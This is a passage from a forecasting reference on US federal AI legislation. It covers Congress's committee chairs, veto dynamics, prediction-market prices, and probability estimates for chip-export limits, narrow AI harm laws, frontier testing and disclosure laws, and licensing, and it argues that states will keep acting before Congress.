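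The change of committee chairs matters more. Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, is in line to replace Jim Jordan, who never gave the DEFIANCE Act a markup. Frank Pallone is in line to chair House Energy and Commerce, and Maria Cantwell to chair Senate Commerce. Both are harder to persuade on preemption than the Republicans they would replace. Pallone got a preemption ceiling removed from the House children's package, and Cantwell blocked the 2022 privacy bill. A broad bill with preemption would probably need both chairs' approval.

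Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has made AI regulation a key part of his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as leader of the Senate Democrats (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper asked both leadership candidates to have a plan ready on the first day, and suggested they consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

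Several senators want a new committee, and its design would affect a bill's chances.

- Hickenlooper, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Ruben Gallego of Arizona have called for a Senate select committee on AI (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallego wants it to study subjects from national security to children's safety and energy use, according to the Office of Senator Gallego.
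- Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefer a joint committee of both chambers. Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946.

The atomic energy committee had the unusual power to send legislation to both chambers. An AI committee with the same power could write one text for the House and Senate, avoiding the kind of split between them that has held up the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Such a committee would also take work away from Pallone and Cantwell, giving them reason to resist it. A committee that could only hold hearings might delay legislation by giving leaders a reason to wait for its findings. Schumer's 2023 AI forums, which Hickok and Rotenberg criticize for meeting behind closed doors, led to a policy roadmap but no major law.

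Two House Democrats and a House Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety, Newsweek reported. According to the Miami Herald, a House Democrat said in June that a group of colleagues would have a framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, by the end of the year.

President Trump will be able to veto anything the new Congress passes, because his term ends 17 days after that Congress does. If all 100 senators voted, an override would take 67 of them, or 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans. Given the administration's campaign against state AI laws, Trump would probably veto a strict bill that left them in place but might sign a moderate one that replaced them. Putting a measure in the annual defense bill gives it some protection from a veto. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

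### Published forecasts and market prices

Few public forecasts address these questions, and each depends on exact wording.

| Market | What counts as yes | Deadline | Price or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | A law that forbids creating products based on large language models, limits how companies train them, bars certain uses, or restricts trade in them with foreigners | January 1, 2027 | 32% in March 2026 |
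| Manifold | A law that overrides state AI regulation, even partly, or penalizes states for it | January 3, 2027 | 38% in November 2025 |
| Polymarket | A law that subjects AI chip exports to "mandatory congressional review with a statutory blocking period" | December 31, 2026 | $41 traded by four people |

The Kalshi terms come from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency app. They would exclude most of the laws this reference has described. A law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks probably would not count, because it would not ban or limit any product. The chip measures probably would not count either, because chips are not language-model products. The GUARD Act probably would count, because it bars a use. With so little time left, the chance of a yes is now about 2 percent.

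The play-money betting site Manifold has a question titled *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, which counts even narrow overrides of state law but excludes executive orders. The market's estimate predates leaders' decision to leave preemption out of the 2025 defense bill and the collapse of the 2026 talks. A reasonable estimate now is about 1 percent.

The Polymarket question has attracted too little money for its price to be informative. But its terms, which appear on the data site Struct, name the AI Overwatch Act, so it should resolve to yes if Trump signs a defense bill containing that measure by December 31.

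Two commentators disagree about whether the next Congress will act on AI, and neither gave a probability. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that AI leaders "should be anticipating some congressional action on safety". Thomas Massie, the departing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

### The estimates

The estimates separate chip exports from other narrow measures because the two are progressing differently. The second row covers any new crime, right to sue or legal duty aimed at a harm from AI, whether it passes alone or as a rider. The third covers laws that require frontier developers to test models or disclose safety information and that override some state law. The fourth covers laws that require government approval before a company releases a model, or that ban a class of advanced AI. Ranges are in brackets.

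| Form | By January 3, 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-export limits, as a rider | 79% (60–90%) | 86% (75–95%) | 92% (80–97%) |
| Narrow law on a harm from AI | 8% (3–15%) | 35% (20–50%) | 68% (40–85%) |
| Testing and disclosure, with some preemption | Under 1% | 7% (2–15%) | 22% (5–45%) |
| Licensing or a ban | Under 0.1% | 1% (0–3%) | 3% (1–10%) |

**Chip exports.** By January 3, the final text has to keep the measures (85 percent), both chambers have to pass it (96 percent), and it has to become law by signature or override (97 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives 79 percent. If the chance of keeping the measures is 70 percent and the other two are slightly lower, the result is about 62 percent. If the measures are dropped, sponsors can try again in the next two defense bills, which is why the estimates rise for later dates.

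A narrow AI harm bill has about an 8 percent chance of becoming law before January. A deepfake or chatbot bill has about a 5 percent chance of being included in the final defense bill, which then has a 93 percent chance of becoming law. The House also has about a 3 percent chance of passing a standalone bill, such as the DEFIANCE Act, in time.

The calculation for narrow laws in the next Congress uses four proposals that sponsors are likely to reintroduce. The Senate figure is the chance that the Senate passes the same text as the House.

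| Proposal | House passes it | Senate agrees | President accepts it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act | 85% | 65% | 80% | 44% |
| Children's online safety, with chatbot rules | 75% | 45% | 80% | 27% |
| NO FAKES Act | 60% | 40% | 85% | 20% |
| A separate chatbot bill | 50% | 40% | 80% | 16% |

The DEFIANCE Act has the best chance of becoming law, an estimated 44 percent, because it has passed the Senate twice and the committee chair who held it up is losing the chairmanship. That estimate is close to the 47 percent average for measures that pass the Senate. An ordinary bipartisan AI bill would have about a one in twelve chance at the start of a Congress.

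The same chairs, objecting senators and president would decide all four outcomes, so a Congress that blocks one is more likely to block the rest. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none passed would be 27 percent. A 20 percent chance that leaders rescue one as a rider lowers that to 22 percent, which would mean a 78 percent chance of at least one law. Reducing the 78 percent to 65 percent because the outcomes are linked is a judgment. The 8 percent chance of a law before January raises the figure to 68 percent.

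Lowering every input by a fifth gives about 54 percent before correcting for shared obstacles and perhaps 45 percent after. A narrow law by January 2029 is therefore likely but far from certain. Congress tends to pass more laws in its second year, which favors 2028, but the sponsors already have finished texts, so a little under half of the chance falls in 2027.

**A testing-and-disclosure law.** Each figure in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

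| Step in the next Congress | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees in both chambers approve a bill | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The Senate reaches 60 votes | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| The House passes it | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| The chambers agree on one text | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| The president accepts it | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| **All five** | **2%** | **9%** | **28%** |
| Otherwise, it passes as a rider | 3% | 8% | 15% |
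| **Total** | **5%** | **16%** | **39%** |

The central total is well above the 6 percent over two years that older technology laws suggest, because both parties' leaders were negotiating a text in September and industry wants part of the bill. The estimate for the Senate vote is the most open to dispute. Preemption could win over the Republicans the bill needs but lose Democrats such as Cantwell, and the table's 45 percent assumes that negotiators find a version narrow enough for both.

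These inputs assume no major AI incident, meaning one that the government blames mainly on an AI system and that kills many people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If such an incident has a 25 percent chance of happening before January 2029 and would raise the chance of a broad law from 16 to 40 percent, the overall estimate is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 40, or 22 percent.

The estimate after a disaster is only 40 percent because incidents often fail to produce federal laws. The ChoicePoint data breach and the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots both led mainly to state laws. Congress moves fastest when a bill already exists. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting on July 30, 2002, five weeks after WorldCom disclosed its accounting fraud. Congress could act that quickly because the House had already passed a version and a Senate committee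 had approved another. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft could similarly speed up legislation after an AI disaster.

**Licensing or a ban.** Without an incident, the chance of either becoming law is about 1 percent, because a bill would need several Republican senators to support stopping American models, and Trump would probably veto it. With an incident, the chance might reach 10 percent, which makes it about 3 percent overall. The estimate depends on what counts as licensing. If the Senate draft required approval of every release, instead of only giving the power to block unsafe models, it would move from the third row of the table to the fourth.

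### Whether states will keep moving first

States passed laws before Congress did on all eight technology subjects compared here, from spam to frontier models. The chance that a state will also be first on the next AI harm that both regulate is about 90 percent. This estimate uses a simple method for forecasting from an unbroken record, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to make nine successes in ten.

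That method has a weakness, because some of the subjects drew attention only after a state had acted. Congress will lead where states have little power, as with chip exports. For consumer harms, though, 90 percent may be too low, since Congress could only be first by acting before any of the fifty states.

States are also almost certain to pass at least 100 AI laws in 2027. They passed more than that in the first half of 2026, and Texas and the other states whose legislatures did not meet that year will be back in session. A federal law could slow state legislation on frontier models, but one like the FRONTIER Act would leave most other state AI laws in place. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly expect the differences among state laws to persist after the midterms, though they think a federal standard is possible.

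### What should change these numbers

| Event | Estimate affected | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders release a defense bill without the chip measures | Chip limits by January 3, 2027 | 79% | Under 5% |
| The House passes the DEFIANCE Act unchanged before it adjourns | Narrow law by January 3, 2027 | 8% | 80% |
| House Judiciary has not marked up the DEFIANCE Act by July 2027 | Narrow law by January 2029 | 68% | 55% |
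| Senate Commerce approves a frontier bill with votes from both parties by mid-2027 | Testing and disclosure by January 2029 | 22% | 35% |
| Trump endorses a specific bipartisan text | Same | 22% | 45% |
| Trump threatens to veto any new duties on developers | Same | 22% | 8% |
| A large state passes a law that would force developers to change their models, effective within a year | Same | 22% | 35% |
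| A court strikes down California's frontier law | Same | 22% | 17% |
| A major AI incident | Same | 22% | 40% |
| A major AI incident | Licensing or a ban by January 2029 | 3% | 10% |

A court ruling against California's law would lower the estimate because companies would have less need for a federal override. Some safety advocates would push harder for a federal law after such a ruling, but they already want one, and the votes they lack are mostly Republican.

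A strict state law that is about to take effect would most closely resemble the event that led to the CAN-SPAM Act. California is the state most likely to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January 2027, so his successor's attitude toward AI companies could also affect federal legislation.
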